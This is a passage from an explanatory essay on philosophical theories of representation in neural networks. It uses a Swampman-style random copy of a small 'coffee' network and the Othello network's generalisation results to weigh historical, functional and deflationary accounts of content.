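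Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar internal patterns across models don't determine what a state represents. They are responding to Huh and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models' internal patterns become more alike as the models get larger, even when some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are all approximating one reality. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the similarity disappeared once they allowed for accidental matches, which are more common in larger models.

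### An identical network without a history

Landau and Keren also discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. If content depends on history, Swampman's brain states have no content at first, although he walks and talks like the original.

The case is easier to set up with networks. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce an exact copy of our small coffee network as it was after its fourth training step. The two networks give the same output for every passage. Every probe, ablation and steering experiment also gives the same result in both, so no such test could reveal that only one has content. A researcher who accepts a historical theory needs the training records as well as the weights.

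When a developer copies a trained network, the new weights have their values because training gave those values to the original weights. A defender of the historical theory can therefore say that the copy shares the original's history, much as a young scrubwren's alarm call gets its content from its ancestors' calls.

Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he can acquire some as he learns from feedback. This reply doesn't apply directly to the random network if nobody trains it further. But Shea also allows functions to come from whatever helps a system to persist, and Harding notes that less successful models soon fall out of use. If developers kept the random network because it recognised coffee, its feature might gradually acquire the function of detecting coffee, even though none of its weights had changed. That content couldn't explain any change in what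 the network does, since the network would behave just as it did before.

Yetman's conditions don't mention history, so both networks could meet them immediately. This fits how researchers test networks, but the standard of correctness then has to come from somewhere else. For the trained network, we can take it from the training targets. For the random one, we would have to choose a task, as Harding does, and someone who wanted a detector of breakfast scenes could choose a different one.

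### More than a useful label

If content is just a convenient gloss, as Egan holds, this disagreement would matter less. The two networks work the same way, and we could call both features "coffee" whenever that helped. Wu replies that we would still have to explain what makes a system suitable for such a description. This is fair, but Egan could explain it by citing correlations and internal processes, without claiming that anything has content.

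Yetman argues that explanations in terms of representation are more than shorthand. The rival explanation is that language models work like look-up tables, matching inputs with stored outputs. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a similar explanation of their Othello network. They trained a version on games that left out a quarter of the possible sequences of play, then tested it on ordinary games. It made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for a version trained on the full data. A list of stored games couldn't explain this, but keeping track of the board could, because it would let the network play well in positions it had never seen.

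This result gives us a good reason to describe the network as tracking the board. We needn't add that its states have the function of tracking it, because a network that got the same weights by chance would make exactly the same moves. Chalmers thinks several kinds of explanation can be useful at once. An explanation of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better, while one in terms of goals and models of the world can be easier to understand and can apply to many systems that work differently inside.

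The functions that come from training do help us predict what more training would change. If the coffee feature is active for a passage about a coffin, the target is 0 and the output is above 0, so another training step will weaken the feature's connection to the output. Calling its response an error leads us to expect this. Egan could answer that we can predict the same thing from the rule for changing weights, without the word "error", and for a network this small, the rule is all we need. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can work through the rule by hand, and knowing which responses count as errors may be the only practical way to guess what further training will correct.
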